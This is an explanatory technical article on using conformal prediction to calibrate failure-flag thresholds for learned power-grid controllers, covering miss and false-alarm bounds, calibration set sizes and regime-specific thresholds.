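# Conformal prediction for failure flags on learned controllers

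## What a failure flag is and how conformal prediction sets its threshold

A failure flag is a yes/no alarm that runs alongside a learned controller, which is a control policy trained on data or in simulation rather than written as rules. When the flag goes up, control passes to a fallback, which may be a more conservative controller, a safe stop or a human operator. The flag usually depends on a single score that rises as the situation looks more suspicious, and it goes up when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from records of past operation. It keeps one chosen error rate of the alarm, for instance the share of good days on which it goes off, below a limit that the operator picks in advance. It needs no probability model of the controller, the weather or the equipment, but it does require past cases and the new case to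 be interchangeable, a condition called exchangeability that power grids often violate.

Learned components need such alarms because an operator can't see their weaknesses by watching a controller that has worked well for months. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, attribute the fragility of these components to difficult training problems, deployment conditions that differ from training conditions, and models that lack robustness.

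### The running example: batteries and voltage on a local network

One example of a learned controller is a neural network that operates several batteries and capacitor banks on a distribution network with rooftop solar panels. A distribution network is the local part of the electricity grid that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses, and capacitor banks raise its voltage when they are on. Every fifteen minutes, the controller reads the loads, the solar output and the charge in the batteries, then sets how fast each battery charges or discharges and which capacitor banks are on. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error in a simulator that rewards low energy losses and penalises voltages outside the permitted band. A run is one day of operation, and it fails if the voltage leaves the band anywhere on the distribution network.

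The example is invented, but researchers are studying similar controllers. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes a voltage controller trained on a simulated 13-node feeder, with corrections from a human-guidance module that coordinates capacitor banks and batteries. The paper starts from the premise that the limited reliability of conventional deep reinforcement learning restricts its use in safety-critical power systems.

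How far an operator can rely on such a controller depends on operating conditions. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of learned controllers for power systems, every method had zero or near-zero voltage violations under conditions similar to those in training. This is weak evidence for the controllers, because the network stayed within its limits even without control. Under heavier loads, the best learned controllers averaged 0.23 violating time steps per episode, compared with 0.33 for voltage droop, a simple conventional rule, and 0.93 with no control. A learned variant trained to keep violations within a set limit averaged 0.83, only slightly better than no control, so a safety term in the training objective does not guarantee safe operation.

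The fallback in the example is a conventional optimiser. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes the nearest real counterpart, a learned agent backed by an optimal power flow calculation. This calculation searches for the cheapest settings that satisfy an explicit model of the network and its devices. It covers one period at a time, so on a network with batteries it does not save charge for the evening peak, which is a reason to leave the learned controller in charge on ordinary days. The score in that system estimates epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from too little relevant experience) about the agent's proposed action. When the score reaches the threshold, the optimiser's action replaces the agent's.

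The invented network can use a similar warning signal. Five separately trained neural networks each estimate how well the proposed settings will work, and the signal is the spread of their estimates. A day's score is the largest spread in any of its 96 quarter-hours, so it exceeds the threshold exactly when the flag goes up at some point that day. The optimiser takes over as soon as the flag goes up.

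### Why the network's own confidence is not an error rate

The confidence that many neural networks already produce, a number between 0 and 1, would be simpler to use but may not be an accurate probability. If a controller attaches 0.95 to its settings, ordinary training does not ensure that 95% of the settings with that label turn out well. Training fits the network's outputs to its training data, and for a pattern of load and sunshine missing from that data, the network still produces a number, possibly a high one. The spread among five networks has a more obvious defect, because a value such as 0.3 does not measure any quantity that an operator cares about.

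*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) argues that anomaly detectors can be very good at ranking cases from ordinary to strange, but that their scores carry no statistical meaning. A practitioner who picks a threshold by eye therefore cannot say how often it will flag normal cases by mistake. The paper covers anomaly scores rather than the confidence outputs of controllers, but those outputs have the same problem. Their order may be informative, but their scale means nothing until someone compares it with actual outcomes.

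The threshold has to come from a calibration set, which consists of past days that played no part in training either the controller or the score. Placing the threshold above 95% of the scores from the training days would not work, because a model is likely to overfit, making its errors smaller on its training data than on new data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that a threshold set from training scores will then tend to be too low. On the network, the flag would go up on far more than 5% of good days.

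The fallback system in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* sets its threshold at a quantile of the scores of critical calibration states, which fixes the fraction of those recorded states that go to the optimiser. Even if the calibration data are fresh, that fraction doesn't directly apply to the next state, which is the one an operator wants to know about. Extending the result to the next state requires an assumption about how it is related to the recorded ones, and a small correction to the quantile.

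### Exchangeability

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution, meaning that (Z₁, …, Zₘ) has the same distribution as (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(m)) for every permutation σ of the indices. For the network, this means that if someone shuffled tomorrow's score in with the scores from the calibration days and removed the dates, the values would give no information about which one was tomorrow's.

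The more familiar assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every day is drawn from the same distribution and no day gives information about any other. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example, restated here in terms of weather. Each of two days is either calm or stormy. The probability that only the first is stormy is 3/8, that only the second is stormy is 3/8, that both are stormy is 1/8, and that neither is stormy is 1/8. Each day is therefore stormy with probability 1/2, but after a stormy first day the probability of a stormy second day drops to 1/4, so the days are dependent. They are still exchangeable because swapping them leaves all four probabilities unchanged.

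In practice, scores can depend on one another and still be exchangeable. If an engineer draws days at random, without replacement, from one recorded year, the hottest day cannot come up twice, so the draws are dependent, but every order is equally likely. A voltage sensor with a fixed error of unknown size also makes the scores dependent, because the error affects every day alike. The scores remain exchangeable, since a mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when the order of the days carries information. If demand grows through the year, for example, the latest day tends to have the highest score, so it is not exchangeable with the earlier days. Cases like this are common in infrastructure.

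### From ranks to a threshold

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of n calibration days and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new day. The learned controller succeeded on every calibration day, so the guarantee applies to a new day on which it would also succeed, and the tolerated error rate α limits false alarms. Limiting missed failures requires a different calibration set. The score formula was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration days, so exchangeable days give exchangeable scores.

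Now sort all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to stand in any of the n + 1 places. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), whose subject is far from power grids, has the plainest wording of the reason: the new point has "no special status" among the calibration data. The probability that the new score is among the k lowest is therefore

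P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k / (n + 1).

For this to be at least 1 − α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and the smallest whole number that will do is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

There is a catch. The rank refers to a list that includes the new score, whereas the operator has to fix the threshold before the new day begins. Happily, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores does the job on its own. If the new score is above it, at least k scores lie below the new one, whose rank is then k + 1 or more. If the new score is not above it, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new one, whose rank is then k or less. So the rule is to flag the day when its score exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score, and

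P(flag on a successful day) = 1 − k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The bound still holds when scores tie, because ties can only make the new score less likely to be strictly above the threshold. Without ties, the false-alarm rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1), provided there are enough calibration days for a k-th score to exist. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the random draw of both the calibration days and the new day, so a particular calibration set can give a threshold that is somewhat too low or too high.

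With α = 0.05 the arithmetic is short.

| Calibration days n | (n + 1) × 0.95 | Threshold | False-alarm rate, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18.05 | none that is finite | 0% (the flag never goes up) |
| 19 | 19 | largest score | 1/20 = 5% |
| 20 | 19.95 | largest score | 1/21 ≈ 4.8% |
| 99 | 95 | 95th smallest | 5/100 = 5% |
| 100 | 95.95 | 96th smallest | 5/101 ≈ 4.95% |

With 99 days, four of the recorded scores lie above the threshold, and a new day's score would raise the flag in exactly five of the 100 places it could rank. With 19 days, the flag goes up only when a new day scores higher than all 19. With 18 days, the formula calls for the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which does not exist. Even the most cautious finite rule, flagging only a day that scores higher than all 18, would raise a false alarm one time in 19, or about 5.3%, which is over the 5% limit. By convention the threshold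 is then infinite, so the false-alarm guarantee holds but the flag never goes up.

The "+1" matters when the calibration sample is small. With 20 calibration days, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) omits the correction, but its stock-market example uses a window of 1,250 trading days and a 10% error target. Under exchangeability, the error rate there would exceed the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

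Monitoring software often expresses the same rule as a p-value. Hennhöfer and colleagues count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one, add one, divide by n + 1, and flag the case if the result is at most α. With 99 calibration days and α = 0.05, this flags exactly the days whose score is above the 95th smallest calibration score. A day whose score exceeds all 99 gets a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 calibration days.

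### Where the method comes from

The procedure above is called split, or inductive, conformal prediction because it splits the data between training and calibration. The original method did not use a split. In *Learning by Transduction* (2013, first published in 1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik sought to attach a measure of confidence to the predictions of a support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, assuming i.i.d. data. Their method tried each possible label for the new case, refitted the machine with that label included, and compared the results. They tested it on handwritten twos and sevens from US postal data. Refitting a large model for every candidate label takes a lot of computation, and practitioners today mostly use a version that Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, which trains the model once and uses a separate calibration set.

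### A bad score keeps the guarantee and ruins the flag

The rank argument holds however poor the score is. Suppose a programming error replaces the spread among the five networks with a new random number each day. The 99 calibration numbers and the new one are still exchangeable, and the threshold is still the 95th smallest, so the flag still goes up on 5% of successful days, as promised. But it also goes up on just 5% of failing days and misses the other 95%.

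Suppose the controller would fail on 10 of 1,000 days. The random score produces about 50 false alarms and catches, on average, half a failure. A score that puts nine of the ten failing days above the threshold has the same guarantee and produces the same 50 false alarms, but catches nine failures. A score can also be worse than random. If all five networks are wrong in the same way, they agree closely on a bad action, and the failing days get the lowest scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues distinguish the validity of the test, which calibration provides, from its power to detect anything, which depends on the detector. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important single decision in applying the method.

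Engineers can improve the score as much as they like, provided they use data other than the calibration days. If they try several scores on the calibration days and keep the one that performs best, the formula is no longer fixed in advance and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

A bad score is also harder to notice in a flag than in the usual applications of conformal prediction. Those usually output a range of values for an unknown quantity, and a poor model gives a range that is obviously too wide to be useful. A flag calibrated on successful days goes up on about one good day in twenty whether the score is excellent or random. An engineer needs to run the flag on some failing days, recorded or simulated, to tell the difference.

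## Choosing which error to bound and how much data that takes

The rank argument applies to the cases in the calibration set, so the choice of cases determines which error the threshold limits. Calibrating on successful days limits false alarms, calibrating on recorded failures limits missed failures, and calibrating on past forecast errors limits how often the next forecast will be off by more than a stated margin. These bounds differ a lot in how useful they are to an operator and how much data they need. A single threshold can rarely keep both missed failures and false alarms low.

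### Misses, false alarms and forecast errors

To limit misses on the battery network, an engineer collects n days on which the learned controller failed and sorts their scores. The flag goes up whenever a day's score is at or above the j-th lowest of them, where

j = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and these half-brackets mean rounding down. If the next failing day is exchangeable with the recorded ones and no scores tie, its score falls below the threshold with probability j/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 19 recorded failures and α = 0.05, j is 1 and the threshold is the lowest recorded score.

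With 18 recorded failures, j is 0, so no recorded score is low enough to serve as the threshold. The only way to guarantee the 5% is to flag every run, which means the learned controller never gets to run. If the operator chose to bound false alarms instead and has too few successful days, the flag never goes up.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, uses one construction to bound both misses and false alarms. He sorts cases into categories and ranks a new case only against calibration cases in its own category. When the categories are the outcomes, here success and failure, each kind of error gets its own bound.

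A bound on forecast errors doesn't account for whether the run failed. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) calibrates how much a neural network overestimates the distance a system will keep from failure. The method switches to a safer controller when the estimate minus that amount is zero or less.

On the battery network, suppose a model forecasts the day's highest voltage, and calibration gives a margin that the forecast error exceeds on at most 5% of days. The flag goes up when the forecast plus the margin is over the upper limit. An overvoltage can then go unflagged only if the forecast error is larger than the margin, so unflagged overvoltages occur on at most 5% of all days. But if the controller fails on one day in 1,000, a flag that never goes up also satisfies this bound. To be sure of missing at most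 5% of the failures with this method, the engineer would need α = 0.00005 and at least 19,999 calibration days, though none of those days has to include a failure.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate an alarm for a small drone on recorded failures. They note that if a controller fails in a share β of its runs and the alarm's miss rate is at most α, then failures without a warning make up at most αβ of all runs. With one failure in 1,000 runs and a 5% miss rate, that is at most one run in 20,000. An operator who can tolerate unwarned failures in a share η of all runs can estimate β from the records and set α to η/β.

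### One threshold, two error rates

For a threshold t, the false-alarm rate is the probability that a successful run scores above t, and the miss rate is the probability that a failing run scores below it. Raising t lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. An engineer who uses the recorded failures to set t cannot also choose the false-alarm rate, which then depends on how the successful runs score.

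No threshold can eliminate both missed failures and false alarms when the scores of failing and successful runs overlap, as real scores do. Wheeler's *Conformal Sets Part 2, Estimating Precision* gives an example from criminal justice, a model that estimates the probability that a person will be arrested again within a year. Catching 95% of the people who were arrested again requires a threshold no higher than 0.19, while leaving 95% of the others unflagged requires one no lower than 0.434, so a threshold between those values meets neither target.

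Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, use a toy problem in which the trade-off has an exact form. The true state of a system is the sum of a sensor reading and a disturbance that the sensor cannot detect, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In one version the system fails when the sum is zero or more. If the flag goes up when the reading passes a threshold, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f satisfy

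√m + √f = 1

at every threshold. With the threshold at zero, both rates are 25%. Lowering it until the miss rate is 5% raises the false-alarm rate to 60%. More calibration data would not help, because the sensor still cannot detect the disturbance. The engineer would need a better score.

Minimising the total number of errors does not settle the matter either. When Farid and colleagues raise the failure limit to 1, the system fails in 12.5% of runs, and the predictor with the fewest errors is one that never predicts a failure. It is right 87.5% of the time but useless, because it misses every failure. An engineer therefore has to decide which error matters more, bound that one, and measure the other on separate data. On the battery network, a missed failure means voltages outside the permitted band, while a false alarm switches control for the day to an optimiser that works safely but wastes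 some of the batteries' value. This is an argument for bounding misses, though it would be weaker if the fallback were an on-call engineer who had to get up at night.

### When failures are rare, most flags are false

Suppose a score is good enough for both rates to be 5%, and the controller fails in one run out of 1,000. In 100,000 runs, the expected counts are:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
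| Failing runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, or 1.9%. On a network where each run is a day, the operator would see about 18 false alarms a year and a true one about every three years. In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, the share of flags that are right is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

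Conformal calibration limits m or f, but not this share, which also depends on π. In a less extreme example from Wheeler, 20% of cases are positive and the threshold flags 90% of them but also 40% of the negatives, so 64% of the flags are wrong. He adds that the same calibration sample can be used to estimate π, so before switching the alarm on, an engineer can at least estimate what share of its flags will be right.

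The estimate holds only while the failure rate π stays constant. If π rises to one in 100 during a stormy month and both error rates stay at 5%, the share of flags that are correct rises from 1.9% to about 16%. An operator who learned to ignore the flag in quiet months would then be ignoring it when failures are more common.

If one run in 1,000 fails and the flag misses 5% of failures, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.095% for half the flags to be correct. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 1,051 successful calibration runs, or nearly three years of data at one run a day. With that minimum, a run would be flagged only if its score were higher than every calibration score. Whether such a high threshold would still catch 95% of failures depends on the score used.

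A flag that is usually wrong still carries information. A run's chance of failure is one in 1,000 before the operator knows anything about it, about one in 53 if it is flagged, and about one in 19,000 if it is not. If the fallback has few drawbacks, acting on a one-in-53 chance may be sensible.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite threshold requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, which is 19 for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. When the limit applies to false alarms, the cases are successful runs, and a network that operates daily collects 99 in just over three months. When it applies to misses, every case has to be a failure. At one failure in 1,000 days, collecting 19 failures takes an expected 52 years and collecting 99 takes 271. A reliable controller therefore fails too rarely in normal operation to provide enough calibration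 data within any useful time, so the engineer has to produce failures in a simulator or by running the controller under unusually hard conditions.

The same shortage affects how engineers divide the failures they have. In one experiment with a simulated drone, Feldman and colleagues had 25 recorded failures. For comparison, they trained standard classifiers on 15 of the failures and kept 10 for calibration, so the lowest miss rate they could enforce was 1/11, or 9.1%. Their own method uses all 25 for both training and calibration, which lowers that limit to 1/26, or 3.8%.

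### From an average to the calibration set at hand

All these minimum sizes belong to the marginal guarantee, whereas an operator has one calibration set and will use one threshold for months.

Take 19 recorded failures with the lowest score as the threshold, and let M be the miss rate that this threshold will actually have. M exceeds some value x only if none of the 19 failures came from the lowest-scoring fraction x of all the failures that could occur. Each failure avoids that fraction with probability 1 − x, so for independent failures

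P(M > x) = (1 − x)¹⁹.

This is the Beta(1, 19) distribution, whose mean of 1/20 agrees with the marginal guarantee. But the probability that M exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the probability that it exceeds 10% is about 14%. The median is 3.6%. Most calibrations therefore do better than the operator asked for, but a minority do much worse, and the operator can't tell from the 19 scores which kind they have.

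In general, with n cases, M follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution. Lindemann and colleagues and Tabbara and colleagues give the same result in terms of coverage, and Tabbara and colleagues state that the coverage from a single calibration set can fall below 1 − α. More data narrows the distribution. Its standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points with 19 failures, 1.5 with 199 and 0.7 with 999. But even with 999 failures and the threshold at the 50th lowest score, M exceeds 5% in nearly half of all calibrations, although usually by well under a percentage point.

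Feldman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they refitted their alarm 1,000 times, each time with 30 fresh failures and a 10% target. Coverage averaged slightly over 90% but varied between fits, though less so with 60 or 120 failures. The Beta result is not exact for their calibration method.

A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with this by including the confidence that the threshold in use meets the limit. If the threshold is the lowest of n scores from recorded failures, the chance that the miss rate M exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So raising the flag at or above the lowest score from 59 recorded failures gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

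| Tolerated rate | Cases for the marginal guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence | Expected years to record the latter at one failure in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 79 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 162 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 819 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 8,200 |

Requiring this confidence also makes the flag go up more often on good days, because the lowest of 59 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 19. The average miss rate is then 1.7%, well under what the operator asked for. An engineer with more failures can avoid some of these extra flags by using a higher threshold. Vovk's general condition is that, if the threshold is the j-th lowest of n scores, the chance of M exceeding x is at most the probability of fewer than j heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. By this rule, 93 failures allow the second-lowest score as the threshold at the same 95% confidence,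 and 124 allow the third-lowest.

A simpler formula raises the coverage level in the ordinary calculation by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where β is now the tolerated chance of a bad calibration set. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, it requires more than 600 failures, ten times as many as the exact calculation.

These figures assume that the failures are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The table does not apply to 59 failing days from three storms, because they are closer to three observations than to 59. The exact Beta distribution also assumes that scores never tie. If some scores do tie, Vovk's condition still suffices and 59 failures are still enough, because a score that ties with the threshold raises the flag.

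### The comparison with PAC-Bayes

Farid and colleagues made the gap between an average guarantee and a single calibration set their main objection to conformal failure prediction. They were responding to a conformal warning system by Luo and colleagues, and their own method uses PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It starts with a probability distribution over possible predictors, fixed before the training data come in, and uses the data to shift that distribution towards predictors that make fewer errors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

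average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved. The training procedure minimises the right-hand side, so the engineer gets a trained predictor and a bound on its errors together. One environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, counts as one case, and an error means either a flag at any point in a successful run or no flag before a failure. Further bounds cover misses and false alarms separately.

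One test of the method used a drone that flies between obstacles, with 10,000 simulated environments to fit the initial distribution and 10,000 more to shift it. Without a failure predictor, the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles and in 51.4% when some obstacles were hidden behind others. The bounds on the predictor's error rate in these two settings were 12.8% and 15.4%, and its error rates in simulation were 10.1% and 12.5%. In 15 real flights in each setting, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. A second test used a robot arm picking up mugs, with three controllers of different quality. The bounds were 8.7%, 13.0% and 14.2%, and the simulated error rates were 5.8%, 10.1% and 11.8%. On the real arm, the middle controller's predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%), just above its bound, but so few trials are only weak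 evidence.

Farid and colleagues ran the conformal comparison on the toy problem, with a 5% target error and many draws of the training data. The average error met the target, but the one-standard-deviation error bars crossed it, and they concluded that many of the individual predictors had errors above 5%. They argued that an engineer with a single data set therefore cannot be sure of getting a predictor that meets the target. With PAC-Bayes, the engineer can make bad predictors as rare as desired by lowering δ, but Farid and colleagues considered this "non-trivial" with conformal prediction.

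Farid and colleagues are right about the ordinary conformal threshold, as the 38% above shows, but wrong that it is hard to repair. The repair, which Vovk had published ten years earlier, is to choose a lower threshold or collect 59 failures where 19 would otherwise be enough. Lindemann and colleagues say that every algorithm in their survey can take a calibration-conditional form. Farid and colleagues also describe a high-probability version of conformal prediction as computationally intractable except in very simple settings, citing *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019). But that paper is about coverage for each individual test case, which it describes in a footnote as very different from Vovk's guarantee for the calibration data actually drawn.

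PAC-Bayes both trains the predictor and bounds its error, while conformal calibration sets one number on top of an existing score, which takes far less data. Even a PAC-Bayes predictor with no training errors, whose distribution had not moved from its prior, would have a bound of about 2% with 10,000 environments and 95% confidence. For a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs, a flag that never goes up has a total error of 0.1%, so a 2% bound on total error is useless. The separate PAC-Bayes bound on misses avoids this problem, but Farid and colleagues note that it depends on how many failures are in the data. The controllers they tested succeeded at most 87.5% of the time. At a success rate of 99.9%, they say, their approach, and statistical approaches in general, may need a large number of training samples to give a meaningful guarantee.

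### An average can hide a regime

Suppose that 10% of the network's failures happen during storms. A flag that misses 1% of the other failures and 41% of the storm failures has an average miss rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

A flag that missed half of the storm failures and none of the others would also meet a 5% limit on the average miss rate. This could easily happen if the simulator contained few storms, since the five networks might then agree on the same bad settings and give the storm failures low scores. Using the calibration set to establish with 95% confidence that the average miss rate is below 5% does not help, because the limit still applies only to the average.

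Vovk describes a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, so neither group has reason to be happy with its advertised error rate of 5%. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. False alarms can also cluster. If hot days are rare enough, a 5% limit on the share of good days that are flagged still allows a flag on nearly every hot day. The operator would then lose the learned controller whenever demand for cooling was high.

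The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each regime, usually called Mondrian conformal prediction. The engineer sorts the recorded failures into storm and non-storm cases, applies the ordinary formula to each group, and has the flag use the threshold that matches the current weather. Vovk proves that the error limit then holds within each group. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) notes that exchangeability within each group is sufficient and that the groups may even use different scores, so storms could have a score designed for them. The engineer has to define the groups before looking at the calibration scores, and the flag has to be able to identify a run's group during the run.

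Each group needs its own full calibration set. If one failure in ten is a storm failure, an engineer must record about 190 failures to get 19 from storms, and about 590 to get 59. Splitting by storm or calm, summer or winter, and weekday or weekend makes eight groups, which need at least 152 failures even if the failures divide evenly. In a group with fewer than 19 failures, the only way to guarantee a 5% limit on misses is to flag every run. That may be reasonable for storms, since the optimiser then runs the network until somebody has evidence that the flag works in bad weather.

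The harm from a mixed calibration set depends on what it contains. Feldman and colleagues simulated a drone that could hit obstacles on either side of a room, and calibrated with 25 failures and a target miss rate of 5%. When all the recorded runs had started on one side, the miss rate climbed steeply as more of the test runs started on the other. When a quarter or a half of the recorded runs came from that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for any mix of test runs. Their score measured similarity to past failures, so a few examples of each kind helped a lot. They would not help in the same way with a score that systematically ranks storm failures low.

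### Why no method covers every individual condition

Further splitting cannot give every exact combination of load, sunshine and battery charge its own guarantee, because exact values of continuous measurements never recur and each group would contain no calibration cases. Provably, no method can solve this by borrowing from nearby conditions without further assumptions. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at almost every individual condition, for every possible distribution of the data, then its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every condition that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Vovk gives a version of this result based on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Barber and colleagues restate it.

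For yes/no outcomes, Vovk shows that each outcome must then belong to the predicted set with probability at least 1 − α. For the network, α = 0.05 means that the method could rule out failure at most 5% of the time, even in conditions where the controller never fails, so the flag would be up almost constantly. This is because a finite record can't exclude a narrow range of conditions, between those on the recorded days, in which the controller always fails. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including those with such a range, wherever it lies.

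The theorem does not apply to conditions that recur with positive probability, such as a storm warning or a particular capacitor bank being out of service. Calibration by group works for these conditions.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without anyone having to name the subgroups beforehand. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. Errors inside a subgroup then make up at most αδ of all cases, and dividing by the subgroup's share, which is at least δ, gives an error rate of at most α within it. Protecting every subgroup of 10% or more at the 5% level this way requires an overall error rate of 0.5%, or 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. Their main theorem is that no method can achieve an essentially shorter expected interval length.

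Bounding the flag's miss rate at 0.5% takes at least 199 recorded failures, close to the 190 needed to collect 19 storm failures. This bound protects every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the failures, including subgroups nobody has thought of. But it lowers the threshold in all weather, which causes more false alarms. Separate thresholds are lower only in the regimes where failures are hard to detect, so they are the better choice when the engineer knows which regimes matter.

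There are intermediate options. Barber and colleagues show that a modified split conformal method can cover a restricted family of subgroups, such as all cases within some distance of a given one, but the method becomes more demanding as the family grows more complex. Assumptions about the data can also replace some of the missing cases. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees for both the calibration data and the individual test case, provided the scores follow a mixture distribution. For forecast errors, Lindemann and colleagues describe dividing each error by an estimate of how much errors vary under the same conditions. This widens the margin in storms and narrows it in calm weather, which tends to even out the error rates, although the formal guarantee is still only for the average.

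## Calibrating on recorded failures to bound missed failures

According to *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), calibrating on successful runs cannot guarantee that a flag will detect failures. Such a guarantee would require either failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. The formula for a threshold based on failures is short. Most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as a failure, which failures are separate cases, and when to read the score.

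### The procedure

The engineer defines failure before looking at any scores. On the battery network, a day fails if the voltage leaves the permitted band while the learned controller runs without interruption. That last condition matters because a takeover can prevent a failure and make the day look like a success in the records.

Next, the engineer collects n independent failures. If one storm causes failures on three days in a row, the engineer should add only one of those days, picked at random, to the calibration set. Every storm then counts equally, so the miss rate is an average over storms rather than failing days.

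The score has to come from a moment when action would still help. If the optimiser needs half an hour to bring the voltage under control, a failing day's score is the largest spread among the five networks recorded at least half an hour before the voltage leaves the band. The largest spread of the whole day might come from the failure itself, so using it would tend to raise the threshold and would count flags that came too late as catches.

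Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built an alarm for test pilots along these lines. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre that fails when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and they scored each failing flight on data from 0.25 seconds before that moment. An alarm after this cut-off counts as a miss, but an earlier one still counts as a catch, so the actual miss rate can be below the target. Taking the highest score up to the cut-off, as on the battery network, removes this slack and allows a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests candidate thresholds against limits on both the false-alarm rate and an "early miss rate".

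The flag goes up whenever the score is at or above the j-th lowest recorded score, with j = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ as before. For 30 failures and α = 0.05, 31 × 0.05 = 1.55, which rounds down to 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores. The flag misses a new failure only if that failure has the lowest score of all 31, so the average miss probability is 1/31, or 3.2%. With 39 failures, the threshold would be the second-lowest score and the average miss probability would be exactly 5%. These are averages over calibration sets, and a threshold set from 30 failures has a 21% chance of missing more than 5% of new failures.

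### Failures that give no warning

With 30 failures, the threshold is the lowest score. Suppose that in 3% of the network's failures, the five networks agree as closely as on a quiet day. There is a 60% chance that at least one of the 30 recorded failures is of this kind, and the flag would then go up almost every day. With 99 failures, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, so it would take five or more such failures to make the flag go up that often, and the chance of this is about 18%. Even an operator who is content with a marginal guarantee therefore has good reason to collect more than the minimum number of failures. The engineer can't drop a failure because its score is low, since the remaining cases would no longer represent the failures that occur.

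*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies the same rule to camera images that contain fire or smoke, using two public detectors and 200 random splits of 4,306 images. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of these images and the other missed 8.4%. With calibrated thresholds, both detectors' average miss rates were at or just below each of the three targets, 10%, 5% and 1%.

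A 5% target produced few false alarms, on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke. At a 1% target, false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, depending on the detector and how it combined its detections into one score. The detector found nothing in some of the missed images, so their score was zero and only an alarm on every image would catch them. Some of the labels were also doubtful, including a plume from a power station's cooling towers that was labelled as smoke. A single doubtful label can determine the threshold when the threshold is the lowest recorded score.

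### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed the warning system that Farid and colleagues criticised. It uses two scores, and low values of both indicate danger, the reverse of the convention used here. The true safety score measures how a situation turned out, for example how close another car came, and the situation was unsafe if this score fell below a set limit. Because the true score isn't known in time to give a warning, the system computes a surrogate safety score from a model's prediction of the next few seconds. The calibration set contains past situations that were unsafe by their true scores, and the system uses their surrogate scores to set the warning threshold.

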